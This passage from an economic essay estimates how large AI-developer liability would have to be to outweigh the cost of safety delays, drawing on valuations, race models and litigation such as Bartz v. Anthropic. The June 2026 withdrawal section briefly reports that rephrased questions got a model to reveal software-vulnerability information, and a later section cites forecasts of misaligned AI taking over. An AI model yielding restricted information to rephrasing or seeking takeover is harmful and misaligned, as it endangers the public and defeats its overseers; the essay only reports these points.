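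Companies estimate these losses from inputs much like P, L and d. EMD Group's *Operating Assets, Liabilities, and Contingent Liabilities* lists the strength of the opponent's arguments, rulings in similar cases, the usual damages, the length of the proceedings and the discount factor.

Bayer has repeatedly booked losses on lawsuits it was still contesting. It added about €1.2 billion to its glyphosate provisions in the second quarter of 2025, after a Missouri appeals court upheld a verdict that it was continuing to appeal, according to TipRanks. Settling can also increase the cost. Bionity's *Bayer confirms 2025 Group outlook, progresses on strategic priorities* reports that more people filed claims after Bayer announced several settlements later that year, and that the company raised its provisions again. OFI Magazine put the number of unresolved claims at about 65,000 in October 2025, up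 from 61,000.

A developer's accounts can be a poor guide to its expected payment. Suppose a developer has already caused a disaster and faces a single $100 billion claim. If it has a 40% chance of losing, its expected payment is $40 billion, but it books nothing. If the chance is 60%, its expected payment is $60 billion, but it might book the whole $100 billion under international rules, less a discount for delay, because losing is the most likely outcome.

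Neither set of rules lets a company book a loss for a disaster that has not happened. A developer that releases a model after too little testing therefore reports the extra revenue at once but reports no legal cost, even if its staff expect the model to cause serious harm. Insurance premiums could bring some of that cost forward, if the insurer knew about the missing tests.

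## Valuing the prize and the part of it a precaution puts at risk

A developer that spends an extra month on testing loses some revenue and perhaps its lead over a rival. For that month, c could be under $1 billion or well over $20 billion, depending mainly on how long a lead in AI lasts.

### What investors pay

In February 2026 Anthropic was worth less than either OpenAI or SpaceX (O'Brien, 2026, *Anthropic’s $380 billion valuation vaults it next to OpenAI, SpaceX*). SpaceX is compared here because it had just merged with Elon Musk's AI company, xAI (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026). A funding round in May raised Anthropic's valuation above OpenAI's for the first time (Fiegerman, 2026, *Anthropic confidentially files for IPO after raising $65 billion*).

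SpaceX and Anthropic have since gone public. The Straits Times' *Anthropic pulled off the biggest IPO ever* (2026) reports that Anthropic's value reached $2.01 trillion on its first day of trading and fell by about $260 billion before the close. OpenAI is still private, and its latest valuation, set in a funding round, was reportedly $1.25 trillion (Deutscher, *OpenAI reportedly raises $11B in new funding at $1.25T valuation*, 2026).

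| Company | February–March 2026 | May–June 2026 | November 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | $380 billion | $965 billion | $1.5 trillion at the listing price, $1.75 trillion at the first close |
| OpenAI | $500 billion, then $852 billion | No new figure | $1.25 trillion |
| SpaceX, including xAI | $1.25 trillion | $2.1 trillion at the first close | About $1.95 trillion |

SpaceX's value is the least informative about AI, because satellite internet and other connectivity services brought in $11.4 billion of its $18.7 billion revenue in 2025, according to *SpaceX IPO targets $28.5 trillion total addressable market* (Lichtenberg, 2026).

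All these prices depend on future sales. Evan Armstrong (2026) estimated in *Is Anthropic Worth $2 Trillion?* that Anthropic's revenue over the previous year was roughly $35 billion, so its listing price was more than 40 times its revenue. Bankers justified such prices with a forecast that Anthropic would have revenue of $190 billion to $200 billion in 2028, according to *Anthropic IPO valuation hinges on $190-200 billion 2028 revenue forecast, sources say* (Wang, 2026).

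In *Change is easy, making money off change is difficult!* (2026), the finance professor Aswath Damodaran calculates the annual revenue Anthropic would need to justify a $2 trillion valuation. If investors want a return of 10% a year and the company eventually keeps 30% of its revenue as profit after tax, it would need close to $1.2 trillion in ten years, or close to $2 trillion if the market takes 15 years to mature.

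### Claimed markets

Companies that are about to go public also publish much larger estimates of their markets. SpaceX told investors in May that its market was worth $28.5 trillion, of which $26.5 trillion was AI. In August the *Wall Street Journal* reported that Anthropic was likely to claim more than $30 trillion in its prospectus (Dina, 2026, *Uber said $6tn. SpaceX said $28.5tn. Anthropic says more*).

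These figures are estimates of the total addressable market, meaning the annual revenue a company would have if it made every sale in its market, which nobody expects. Dina compares the $30 trillion with last year's combined revenue of $2.4 trillion at 191 listed American technology companies. Uber claimed a $6 trillion market in 2019 by counting the value of every journey by private car and public transport.

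Anthropic's number is so large because it reportedly covers all the work AI models could do, including work employers now pay people to do. In *Anthropic的30万亿美元叙事* ("Anthropic's $30 trillion story," 2026), written for the Chinese business outlet Yicai, Lu Yuan explains why little of this value would reach the company. Suppose a business spends $100 on a task and AI cuts the cost to $60. The business might keep $20 of the saving, and a cloud company and a specialist software firm might take $5 each. Customers would get some of the rest because of competition, and the model's developer would get only part of what remained.

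Damodaran calls an earlier $22 trillion estimate of xAI's market "more hallucination than estimate". Even an accurate estimate of market size shouldn't be compared with a damage award, because it counts every seller's revenue before costs, while a precaution can cost a developer only the profits it would otherwise have made.

### From a valuation to the prize

A valuation is closer to what the test needs, but it already averages over winning and losing. Suppose a developer will be worth $3 trillion if it leads the race and $1 trillion if it trails (both assumed). If investors give it a 25% chance of leading, they should value it today at $1.5 trillion:

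**25% × $3 trillion + 75% × $1 trillion = $1.5 trillion**

The prize is the difference between the two outcomes, $2 trillion. It is larger than the company's present value because the better outcome has only a 25% weight in today's price. The prize could be much smaller if the two outcomes were closer in value. A developer worth $1.6 trillion if it leads and $1.4 trillion if it trails might also be worth $1.5 trillion today, but its prize would be only $200 billion.

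Share prices therefore don't directly show the value of the prize, but Bernstein and Cummings (2026) provide a rough check in *The Fantastical Promises of a $2 Trillion IPO*. They calculate that Anthropic would need $519 billion of revenue in 2031 to justify a $2 trillion valuation, and that with about half that revenue it would be worth $1 trillion less. If falling behind halved a developer's sales, the prize would be about $1 trillion. They think the $2 trillion valuation looks like a bubble, which would inflate the prize too. But a developer that believes the optimistic forecasts will act on them even if they are wrong.

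### Does the winner take everything?

The existence of several trillion-dollar AI companies is weaker evidence than it seems that the race will have more than one winner. Investors may expect a single winner but not know which company it will be. If three companies each had a one-in-three chance of becoming the only survivor, and the survivor would be worth $5 trillion, each would be worth about $1.7 trillion today.

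Sales are better evidence. Anthropic had about $17 billion in revenue in the third quarter of 2026, while OpenAI ended that quarter with sales running at $50 billion a year, according to Deutscher. The lead has also changed hands. OpenAI started well ahead with ChatGPT and lost ground to Anthropic in early 2026, but its growth picked up after it launched its GPT-5.6 Sol model in June. Anthropic's quarterly growth then slowed from 144% to about 45%.

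Leaders also have trouble keeping their advances to themselves. Evan Armstrong reports that Anthropic says 5% to 7% of its revenue came from customers who were breaking its rules. Most were AI labs using Claude's answers to train their own models, a practice called distillation. When rivals can copy a leader this way, part of what the leader spends on its models also helps improve theirs.

Other evidence suggests that customers stay even when the best model changes. PitchBook's *Anthropic* (2026) estimates that a lead on benchmarks loses half its value in six to 12 months, but that switching costs last longer. Its example is Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, which many businesses have built into how they test and release software. Anthropic also reports that business customers who were paying it a year ago now pay about nine times as much. That figure excludes individual subscribers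 and comes from a period when Anthropic was gaining on its rivals, so it doesn't show how loyal customers would be if Anthropic fell behind.

All of this describes a race in which people do most of the research. The argument for a permanent lead is that an AI system able to improve itself would speed up its developer's research, which would widen the lead and speed up the research again. A rival three months behind today might then fall years behind. Anthropic seems to take this argument seriously, given how heavily its business plan relies on recursive self-improvement.

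A few companies could reach that point at nearly the same time. The leader could also run short of computing power, or a government could step in, as Washington did with Anthropic in June. Recent history supports treating leads as temporary, but it can't rule out a permanent one. Even a modest chance of a permanent lead can account for most of c, so it makes sense to estimate the cost of a delay under both assumptions.

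### Pricing a delay by lost revenue

If leads are temporary, a month's delay costs roughly what the new model would have earned in that month, over and above what the old model earns. For a developer with $17 billion of quarterly revenue, an assumed loss of 10% for one month comes to about $0.6 billion:

**$17 billion ÷ 3 × 10% ≈ $0.6 billion**

The 10% could be too low. Models less than six months old produced more than 80% of Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter, and Evan Armstrong compares the business to Hollywood, where a studio depends on its next film. If a month's delay wiped out 80% of that month's revenue, it would cost about $4.5 billion. That is an upper bound, because most customers would have kept paying for the previous models if the new ones hadn't been available. The rapid turnover among Anthropic's own models shows that customers upgrade quickly, not that they would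 leave without an upgrade.

Lost revenue also overstates lost profit, because a developer that serves fewer customers needs less computing power. But while the developer loses one month of sales if the next model still arrives on its original date, all of its future profits arrive a month late if every later model slips too. At the 12% discount rate used earlier for a risky technology company, a one-month wait reduces the value of those profits by about 0.9%, or $14 billion for a company worth $1.5 trillion. A precaution that delays one release therefore costs much less than one that delays the research behind all later releases.

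This method suits routine releases in a market where customers can choose among several good models. It also suits a precaution that rivals must take, since no developer then gains an advantage.

### Pricing a delay by the lost lead

If the first company to reach some threshold keeps its advantage, the cost of a delay is the value of the prize multiplied by how much the delay lowers the chance of winning. With the $2 trillion prize assumed above, each percentage point costs $20 billion.

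It is harder to estimate how many percentage points a one-month delay takes off a developer's chance of winning. Suppose the gap between two developers' finishing dates is equally likely to be anything up to 24 months in either direction. If one developer delays by a month, the winner changes only if that developer would otherwise have won by less than a month. The chance of this is 1 in 48, so the delay lowers the developer's chance of winning by about 2 percentage points. The table repeats the calculation for other assumed ranges.

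| Largest possible gap, in either direction | Chance lost through a one-month delay | Cost if the prize is $2 trillion | Cost if the prize is $1 trillion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 months | 1 point | $20 billion | $10 billion |
| 24 months | 2.1 points | $42 billion | $21 billion |
| 6 months | 8.3 points | $167 billion | $83 billion |

A developer loses more by waiting a month when the race is closer. One with a secure two-year lead would give up almost nothing, and one two years behind would also lose little, because the month would be unlikely to change who wins.

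Investors sometimes behave as if technical leadership were worth this much. According to Damodaran, when Jeff Dean, Google DeepMind's chief scientist, left in 2026 to found a start-up, Alphabet lost 5.4% of its market value, or more than $100 billion. A one-day fall in a share price is weak evidence, though, and Damodaran expects the industry to depend less on individual stars as it matures.

Using this method for an ordinary delay means assuming both that the leader will stay ahead for a long time and that this particular month could decide who leads. The second assumption is easy to overlook. A developer that releases ten models on the way to self-improving AI cannot count the full risk of losing the race for each one. Delaying the sale of a finished model may not slow research at all if the company's own researchers keep using it.

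Some large investors should also care less about the lost lead than the company does. Microsoft and Nvidia have both put money into Anthropic as well as OpenAI. If a delay shifts a percentage point of the chance of winning from one company to the other, such an investor loses on one holding and gains on the other. But these investors don't decide when a model comes out.

### A race that punishes caution

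In *Racing to the Precipice* (2016), Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman modelled the trade-off between safety and speed when several teams compete to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a level of skill and chooses a safety level between 0 and 1. A team's score is its skill minus its safety level, and the highest score wins. The winner's safety level is also the chance that its AI does not cause a disaster, so a winner with a safety level of 0.7 has a 30% chance of causing one.

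A team receives 1 if it wins without a disaster, and nothing if any team causes a disaster. If a rival wins safely, the team receives 1 − e, where e is the "enmity" between teams. Losing to a rival is as bad as a disaster when enmity is 1, and a team doesn't mind who wins when it is 0.

Suppose the teams know each other's skill. The runner-up can overtake the leader only by being less safe, and it has to cut its safety below the leader's by more than the difference in skill. If the leader's safety is s, overtaking is worth at most s minus the skill gap to the runner-up, while staying behind is worth (1 − e) × s. The leader can therefore keep its place with a safety level of up to:

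**s = skill gap ÷ e**

It has no reason to choose less, and 1 is the maximum. With a skill gap of 0.2, the result depends heavily on how much the teams mind losing.

| Enmity (e) | What a safe loss is worth, compared with a safe win | Leader's safety | Chance of disaster |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Nothing | 0.2 | 80% |
| 2/3 | One third | 0.3 | 70% |
| 0.2 | Four fifths | 1 | 0% |

The middle row uses the assumed values of $3 trillion for leading and $1 trillion for trailing. The model's units don't correspond to months or dollars, so its disaster rates are not forecasts.

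Adding teams can raise the danger, and so can telling teams more about their own and each other's skills. Better-informed teams take more risks, because a team that knows exactly how close its rival is can see how much caution it can take without falling behind. Public rankings of AI models give developers some of that information.

The model also implies a limit on what liability can do. The winning team already loses everything in a disaster, yet it still cuts corners when a rival is close. A court that took the whole company afterwards would add nothing to that threat. A penalty would deter the team further only if it left the team worse off than having nothing, which limited liability normally prevents. Damages could still make a difference for smaller harms that the company would survive. The model assumes a single finish line, so it shows what follows from a winner-take-all race but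 not whether AI is one.

Anthropic describes a milder version of the same trade-off in its prospectus, warning that safety measures may slow its progress against competitors and affect its revenue growth, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Says Model-Theft Safeguards Delayed Frontier Training by More Than a Month* (2026). The company had put off training a new frontier model for more than a month while it improved its defences against theft.

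This shows that a leading developer will sometimes give up a month, but the theft of the model would also have let somebody else take Anthropic's lead, so the precaution protected part of the prize. Testing a model for dangers to strangers does not protect the prize in this way. Mowshowitz reads the prospectus as saying that Anthropic will not slow the frontier on its own and wants any slowdown to cover the whole industry. In the model and in the table of finishing dates, a delay that every developer shares does not change the order of the race.

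### The June 2026 withdrawal

On June 12, 2026, Anthropic announced that it was taking offline its two newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The US Commerce Department had barred foreign nationals from using them, according to Roytburg (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO pitch has a new problem*. Amazon's researchers had reportedly found that rephrasing a question could get Fable to reveal information about software vulnerabilities, and had told the White House. Anthropic called the flaws minor and said rival models could find the same ones.

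The withdrawal is the closest thing to an experiment on how much lost time costs a leading developer. Anthropic removed only its newest models, so customers could still use older versions of Claude, much as they would during a delayed release.

Any immediate loss was too small to pull Anthropic's second-quarter revenue below its forecast. Fiegerman reported on June 1 that the company expected $10.9 billion, and actual revenue was $11.6 billion. But the models went offline less than three weeks before the quarter ended, and sales may already have been well ahead of the forecast.

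The third quarter gives a very generous upper limit. Had revenue gone on growing by 144% a quarter, Anthropic would have taken in about $28 billion, or $11 billion more than it did. Blaming the withdrawal for the whole $11 billion would be absurd, since revenue growing at that pace would multiply 35-fold in a year. The slowdown also had other plausible causes:

- OpenAI's new model, which came out in the same month, and cheaper open-weight models both competed with Fable over the summer.
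- Anthropic cut off the customers who were breaking its rules in August and September. If they had brought in 5% to 7% of the quarter's revenue, losing them for all three months would have cost about $1 billion.
- Mowshowitz adds that many users disliked several of Anthropic's other models, that Fable had problems with data retention, and that some people think AI use dips in the summer.

The withdrawal also did damage that an ordinary delay would not. It gave customers reason to think the government could switch off a product they relied on, and it came during a wider feud between Anthropic and the Pentagon. David Linthicum, a cloud analyst quoted by Roytburg, thought foreign customters might turn to suppliers in their own countries. A developer that postpones a launch for testing doesn't give customers that worry or take away a product they have started using.

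The episode is therefore consistent with a one-month delay costing $0.6 billion or several times that. It is even weaker evidence of what the lost lead cost. Anthropic's valuation rose from $965 billion before the withdrawal to $1.5 trillion in November, so investors clearly did not think it had lost the race. But a $20 billion loss could easily go unnoticed in a rise of more than $500 billion.

### Motives that money leaves out

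The founders of these companies have goals besides profit, and at Anthropic they have the power to pursue them. According to Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), a company organised by Anthropic's seven founders has 50.1% of the votes on most shareholder matters, through a share with no claim on profits. A trust whose members have no financial stake can choose most of the board. As a public benefit corporation, Anthropic must also balance its shareholders' financial interests against the responsible development of AI for humanity's benefit.

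These arrangements allow Anthropic to accept a delay that loses money, but they don't guarantee that it will. Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026) suggests that some investors may pay less for the shares because of the company's legal status. Mowshowitz thinks the prospectus plays down both the danger of AI and the company's willingness to make real sacrifices for safety.

Concern about safety can also make a developer hurry. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has put the chance that AI destroys humanity at between 10% and 25%, according to Nolan. Somebody who believes that may give up $20 billion for a month of useful testing, but refuse to wait at any price if a less careful rival would probably get there first. Ambition and pride can also make founders hurry, even if they worry less about the danger.

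An estimator could represent these motives by adding to c what a founder would pay to stay ahead, or subtracting what the founder would pay for safety. Past decisions, such as Anthropic's delay to prevent theft, give some idea of the amounts. But that delay protected the company's lead as well as the public, so it can't show how much Anthropic would pay to protect the public alone.

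## Calculating the liability that would change the decision

A judgment of about $1.2 billion might be enough to persuade a developer to take a cheap precaution that protects chatbot users, and American courts have made companies pay more than that. Persuading it to give up part of its lead can require a judgment in the trillions of dollars, which no company could pay.

### The break-even formula

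A developer takes a precaution when Δq × P × L × d is at least c. Solving for L gives the break-even liability:

**L\* = c ÷ (Δq × P × d)**

This is where the baker's $125,000 came from: $1,000 ÷ (0.02 × 0.5 × 0.8).

L\* must also be no larger than K, the most that claimants could collect. If L\* is $3 trillion and K is $1.5 trillion, no award can make the precaution worth its cost, because claimants could collect only half of L\*.

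Dividing the cost of the precaution by the risk reduction (c ÷ Δq) gives the smallest harm that would justify the precaution if the developer paid for all of the harm immediately. Dividing the result by P × d accounts for the chance that the developer never pays and for the delay if it does.

### Three cases

All the inputs below are assumed, and so is the developer's value of $1.5 trillion.

| | Harm to chatbot users | Large cyberattack | Catastrophe |
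|---|---|---|---|
| Cost of the precaution (c) | $100 million | $1.5 billion | $15 billion |
| Risk reduction (Δq) | 20 points | 1 point | 1 point |
| Payment probability (P) | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Discount factor (d) | 0.7 | 0.6 | 0.4 |
| Smallest harm that justifies the cost (c ÷ Δq) | $500 million | $150 billion | $1.5 trillion |
| **Break-even liability (L\*)** | **$1.2 billion** | **$500 billion** | **$7.5 trillion** |

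The discount factors correspond to waits of about three, four and a half, and eight years, discounted at 12% a year. At a 4% rate, L\* would be about $0.9 billion, $360 billion and $4.1 trillion, which changes none of the conclusions.

#### Harm to chatbot users

The developer postpones an update for a few weeks to test how its chatbot treats people in distress, which cuts the chance of a wave of serious injuries from 30% to 10%. The delay breaks even if those injuries would lead to $1.2 billion in liability, equal to 600 deaths at the $2 million each assumed earlier. Johnson & Johnson owed $2.1 billion after its appeal in a single talcum powder case, so a developer could reasonably expect liability of this size and run the tests.

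Customers give the developer another reason to spend on safety. Tsoy (2026), in *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment*, models a company that sells access to its AI model to several competing businesses, such as travel agencies whose chatbots might give customers bad legal advice. The businesses will pay more for a safer model, so the developer recovers part of its safety spending even if nobody can sue it. It may still spend too little, because the businesses keep some of the benefit. Making the developer liable has similar results in the model. In practice, a liable developer might pass some of the damages to customers through higher fees, which would weaken the deterrent.

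A stranger whose computer is infected by a worm has no such influence, because they weren't going to buy anything from the developer. Trout concludes that market pressure adds much less to liability when an accident hurts outsiders.

#### A large cyberattack

In this example, the precaution is a delay of about two and a half months to make the model harder to use for writing worms. At the earlier estimate of $0.6 billion a month, the delay costs about $1.5 billion. The break-even liability of $500 billion is more than 20 times what BP paid private claimants after Deepwater Horizon and more than twice the payments for the first 25 years of the tobacco settlement.

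The largest award in the earlier $50 billion cyberattack example was $21.6 billion. A developer that expected to owe that much would spend at most $65 million to remove a percentage point of risk (0.01 × 0.5 × 0.6 × $21.6 billion). That would pay for a lot of extra testing staff, but only about three days of delay. Punitive damages of nine times the compensation would raise the total award to $216 billion, still less than half of L\*.

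The developer may be right not to wait. Waiting lowers the risk of a $50 billion attack by one percentage point, which prevents an expected $500 million of harm, a third of what the delay costs the developer. But some of that cost may be sales that go to a rival instead, which are not a loss to society. L\* measures only what would change the developer's decision, so a separate calculation is needed to establish whether it should change.

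#### A catastrophe

Suppose an engineered epidemic kills a million people. At $10 million per death, the damages would be $10 trillion. The precaution lowers the developer's chance of winning a $1.5 trillion prize by one percentage point, an expected loss of $15 billion, and prevents an expected $100 billion of harm.

This precaution is clearly worth taking, but the developer would have to expect to pay $7.5 trillion in damages to break even on it. That is five times the developer's value and more than 30 times the tobacco settlement.

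### The most a developer will give up

Replacing L with K gives the most that the threat of damages can make a developer spend on a precaution:

**Maximum spending = Δq × P × d × K**

With the catastrophe's inputs and a K of $1.5 trillion, the maximum is $3 billion. It stays the same whether the court awards $2 trillion or $200 trillion, because the shareholders lose everything once the award reaches $1.5 trillion.

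When the main cost of a precaution is a lower chance of winning, c equals that loss of chance multiplied by the prize. The developer then takes the precaution only if:

**Loss of chance × prize ≤ Δq × P × d × K**

If K equals the prize, the prize's value cancels out of the calculation. The developer will give up at most Δq × P × d, which is 0.01 × 0.5 × 0.4, or 0.2 percentage points of its chance of winning. This is true whether the prize is worth $1 billion or $100 trillion, because a more valuable prize increases both what the developer could lose by waiting and what it could lose in court.

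In the earlier example where rivals could finish up to 24 months apart, a one-month delay lowered the developer's chance of winning by 2.1 percentage points. At that rate, a developer willing to give up 0.2 points would delay by about three days. Even if a court were certain to take the whole company immediately (P and d both equal 1), the developer would give up at most one point of its chance of winning for each point of risk it removed. The public might want the developer to give up much more, since the harm in this case is almost seven times the prize.

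The limit of 0.2 points assumes that K will be $1.5 trillion when the payment is due. If investors expect the value of a company worth $1.5 trillion today to grow by 12% a year, they expect K to be about $3.7 trillion in eight years. That growth cancels the discount, so the limit rises to 0.5 points, or about a week.

However, many precautions don't reduce the developer's lead. At a limit of $3 billion per percentage point, the developer can justify spending up to $300 million on a filter that removes a tenth of a point. Liability can therefore justify many good safeguards even when it is too small to justify a delay.

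### After a win, and after a disaster

K also depends on how the race turns out. Suppose, as before, that a developer will be worth $3 trillion if it leads and $1 trillion if it trails, so the prize is $2 trillion. If it has won by the time it has to pay, K is $3 trillion, or 1.5 times the prize, and the limit is 0.3 percentage points. If it has lost, K is $1 trillion, or half the prize, and the limit is 0.1 percentage points.

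Once a developer has won the race, a month's delay no longer threatens the prize and costs only that month's revenue, estimated earlier at between $0.6 billion and $4.5 billion. With a K of $3 trillion, the threat of damages in the catastrophe case would justify spending up to $6 billion to remove a percentage point of risk. That is more than the month's delay would cost, but K falls to zero if the winner has become powerful enough to ignore the courts.

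A disaster may also destroy much of the company's value before anyone sues. Suppose the value falls from $1.5 trillion to $500 billion.

| | If the disaster leaves $500 billion | If it leaves nothing |
|---|---|---|
| Expected loss of business that the precaution prevents | $10 billion | $15 billion |
| Expected damages that it prevents | $1 billion | $0 |
| Total, compared with a cost of $15 billion | $11 billion | $15 billion |

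Fear of ruin deters the company much more than fear of a lawsuit here, because it doesn't depend on a plaintiff or an eight-year wait. Liability adds less deterrence as the company's own potential losses from the disaster grow.

These figures still cover only money. Trout criticises the standard model of judgment-proof companies for leaving out future profits and everything owners value besides money. Basing K on market value includes the profits but not other things a founder might dread, such as losing control of the company or being blamed for a million deaths.

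### Smaller disasters and negligence

The formula covers precautions that make a disaster less likely. Other precautions limit the damage if one happens, for example by restricting how many computers a misused model can attack at once. *Judgment Proofness Under Four Different Precaution Technologies* (Dari Mattiacci and de Geest, 2003) shows that limited assets affect these two kinds of precaution differently.

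If a disaster has probability q and a precaution cuts the award from L₁ to L₂, the developer saves:

**q × P × d × (L₁ − L₂), with neither award counting for more than K**

Ramakrishnan gives the example of a developer with less than $1 trillion in assets. It can release a model in a way that carries a 1% risk of $1 trillion in property damage, or in a more profitable way that carries a 1% risk of $5 trillion. Under strict liability, either award would cost the developer only its total assets, K, so it chooses the more profitable release.

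The extra incentive from negligence raises the limit. In the catastrophe case, suppose the precaution cuts the risk from 2% to 1% and also cuts the chance of having to pay from 50% to 10%. The developer's expected payment falls from $6 billion to $0.6 billion. The precaution now saves it $5.4 billion instead of $3 billion, and L\* falls from $7.5 trillion to about $4.2 trillion. The saving is still well below the precaution's $15 billion cost.

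Ramakrishnan also sees a practical advantage in negligence. Unlike strict liability, it lets a company's lawyers tell its leaders that better testing offers some protection against insolvency.

### Which input matters most

L\* doubles if c doubles or if Δq, P or d is halved. The inputs differ mainly in how uncertain they are. The table shows the effect of varying one input at a time over an assumed range in the cyberattack case.

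| Input | Range | L\* | Highest L\* ÷ lowest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost of the precaution (c) | $0.6 billion to $42 billion | $200 billion to $14 trillion | 70 |
| Risk reduction (Δq) | 5 points to 0.1 points | $100 billion to $5 trillion | 50 |
| Payment probability (P) | 80% to 10% | $310 billion to $2.5 trillion | 8 |
| Discount factor (d) | 0.84 to 0.40 | $360 billion to $750 billion | 2 |

The lowest cost is one month of lost revenue, and the highest is the cost of losing a month's lead when the prize is $2 trillion. The choice between these two ways of pricing a delay affects L\* more than anything a court does. Even if courts always made the developer pay immediately, L\* would still be $150 billion.

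With the most favourable value of every input, L\* falls to about $18 billion, a little less than the largest award in the cyberattack example. So liability could change this decision, but only if the delay cost little and was very effective, and the courts were fast and reliable. With the least favourable values, L\* exceeds $1,000 trillion, which means that no payment would change the decision.

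Estimates of the risk reduction vary so much partly because people disagree about how likely a catastrophe is. Gan (2026) collects several estimates of the chance of an AI catastrophe in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*. The median estimates in surveys of AI researchers are 5% to 10%. The forecasting group Samotsvety put the chance that misaligned AI takes over by 2100 at 25%, and the AI Futures Project, a research group, uses 75% for a very fast race. The table shows what each estimate would mean for a $15 billion precaution that removes a tenth of the risk, with the other inputs for the catastrophe unchanged.

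| Chance of catastrophe | Risk reduction | L\* |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.5 points | $15 trillion |
| 25% | 2.5 points | $3 trillion |
| 75% | 7.5 points | $1 trillion |

Only the last figure is below the developer's value of $1.5 trillion. The comparison is rough because the estimates describe different events and cover the whole industry rather than one company. Also, if AI took over, there might be no courts left to award damages and P would be close to zero, so the people most worried about AI may have the least reason to fear lawsuits.

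### Rivals who would build anyway

Criminals who can't use one developer's model may use another's. Suppose the delay in the cyberattack case lowers the chance that the developer's model causes an attack by one percentage point, but in 60% of the cases where the delay stops attackers from using that model, they succeed with a rival's instead. The total risk then falls by only 0.4 percentage points.

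The developer's own liability still falls by the full amount, so L\* remains $500 billion. But the smallest harm that would justify the delay for society rises from $150 billion to $375 billion. Total risk could even increase if customers switch to a more dangerous model. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) warns that a developer that delays a release for more testing may lose market share to less cautious competitors.

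A rival that faces the same liability has its own reason to be careful, which should reduce this displacement, but a foreign rival may not face that liability. Weil warns that strict rules in one country could push AI development into others, and that victims may struggle to collect from a foreign company that has few assets in their country.

A developer can also add to the danger by making its rivals hurry. Weil imagines a developer that publishes details of its model, which helps slower companies catch up and leads the front-runners to speed up and take less care. He concedes that it would not be "appropriate or feasible" to hold the developer that published liable for the resulting harm. An estimator should therefore leave this harm out of Δq, even if it is the most important effect of the developer's decision.

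#### How much one careful developer achieves

Gan models three companies racing from AI that can automate programming to AI that outperforms human experts in every field. Each company chooses how much of its computing power to devote to making its models more capable. A catastrophe caused by any of them wipes out all three.

| | Share spent on capability research | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
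| All three race | 50% each | 75% |
| One holds back | 0.06% for one, 35% for the others | 57% |
| All three hold back | 0.06% each | 6% |

One company acting alone achieves about 27% of the reduction that all three could achieve together. Its rivals slow down, but not by much. As in the earlier race model, damages would add little to the incentives.

Gan calls the numbers illustrative. The 75% is an assumption taken from the AI Futures Project, and Gan set the reward for speed at the level that makes racing companies spend 50% on research. At that level, if one of three evenly matched companies is delayed by a month, its chance of winning falls by about 1.6 percentage points. This is close to the 2.1 points in the finishing-date example, but it isn't independent evidence, since neither figure comes from observing a real race.

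#### When waiting offers no protection

Tan (2025), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, examines a more extreme race, in which a rival will release an equally dangerous system if the first company doesn't. Suppose a release costs $100 billion and has a 90% chance of going safely, in which case it wins $200 billion. A disaster costs each of the two rivals $2 trillion. (These figures are assumed.)

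- A company that releases first expects to lose $120 billion (90% × $200 billion − 10% × $2 trillion − $100 billion).
- A company that lets its rival go first expects to lose $200 billion (10% × $2 trillion).

Releasing is better by $80 billion, even though it loses money. A worse disaster would not change this $80 billion advantage, because both companies suffer the disaster no matter which one causes it.

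A penalty that falls only on the company that released the system changes the comparison. In this example, a penalty above $800 billion would make waiting the better choice. If the prize were $2 trillion, the penalty would have to exceed $17 trillion.

Tan calculates that the penalty should be twice each player's loss from a disaster, or $4 trillion in this case, so that whoever goes first takes both losses into account. He accepts that nobody could put up that much money when the disaster is global ruin, but argues that smaller penalties still help. He also warns that a company might see losing the money as a reasonable price for total dominance.

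The model's strongest assumption is that waiting achieves nothing. If the rival is six months behind, the leader can use some of that time to make its system safer, and the danger no longer cancels out of the calculation.

Real developers may also react to competition in ways not included in the arithmetic. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), people chose between safe and unsafe development in a simulated race, and falling behind pushed them towards the unsafe option. A company far behind should lose little by waiting because its chance of winning is small, but an estimator may need to give it a higher c than that chance alone would justify.

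### Common errors

Four mistakes can produce a confident answer that is badly wrong.

- Comparing totals, such as a $21.6 billion award and a $1.5 trillion valuation. A calculation that doesn't name a precaution probably contains this mistake.
- Counting the discount twice, by multiplying a company's current market value by d. In the catastrophe case, this turns a limit of 0.5 percentage points into 0.2.
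- Using market size as profit. One month of a $30 trillion market is $2.5 trillion. If a short delay appears to cost more than the whole company is worth, this is probably why.
- Ignoring K. With the catastrophe's inputs, the threat of $70 trillion in damages would seem to justify spending $140 billion on the precaution, when the real limit is $3 billion. The error is easy to spot when the expected payment keeps growing with the harm, long after the money has run out.

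## Checking the result against what AI developers have paid

AI developers have paid far more for copying books than for injuring people. Anthropic agreed in 2025 to pay authors $1.5 billion, but as of early December 2026 no jury appears to have ordered a developer to pay damages for a death linked to a chatbot.

The calculation predicts that liability will lead developers to take cheap precautions but will not slow their most advanced work. Developers have mostly behaved this way, which is decent evidence for the first prediction but weak evidence for the second, because slower development would not have prevented many of the harms in these lawsuits.

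### Bartz v. Anthropic

In August 2024 the writers Andrea Bartz, Charles Graeber and Kirk Wallace Johnson sued Anthropic for copying their books. The company had downloaded more than seven million pirated copies of books from online "shadow libraries" in 2021 and 2022. In June 2025 Judge William Alsup found that training AI on copyrighted books was legal but that Anthropic had wrongly acquired millions of them from pirate sites, according to the Associated Press' *Judge approves a $1.5B Anthropic settlement over pirated books* (2026).

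Alsup then let the three authors sue on behalf of other copyright owners, and the case eventually covered 482,460 works. US copyright law sets a range of damages for each work, known as statutory damages, so the owners did not have to prove any lost sales.

| Damages per work | When they apply | Total for 482,460 works |
|---|---|---|
| $200 | The copier had no reason to know it was infringing | $96 million |
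| $750 | Usual minimum | $362 million |
| $30,000 | Usual maximum | $14.5 billion |
| $150,000 | The copier infringed wilfully | $72.4 billion |

The highest total was about 40% of Anthropic's value at the time. The two sides settled for $1.5 billion, 2% of that total, or roughly $3,100 a work.

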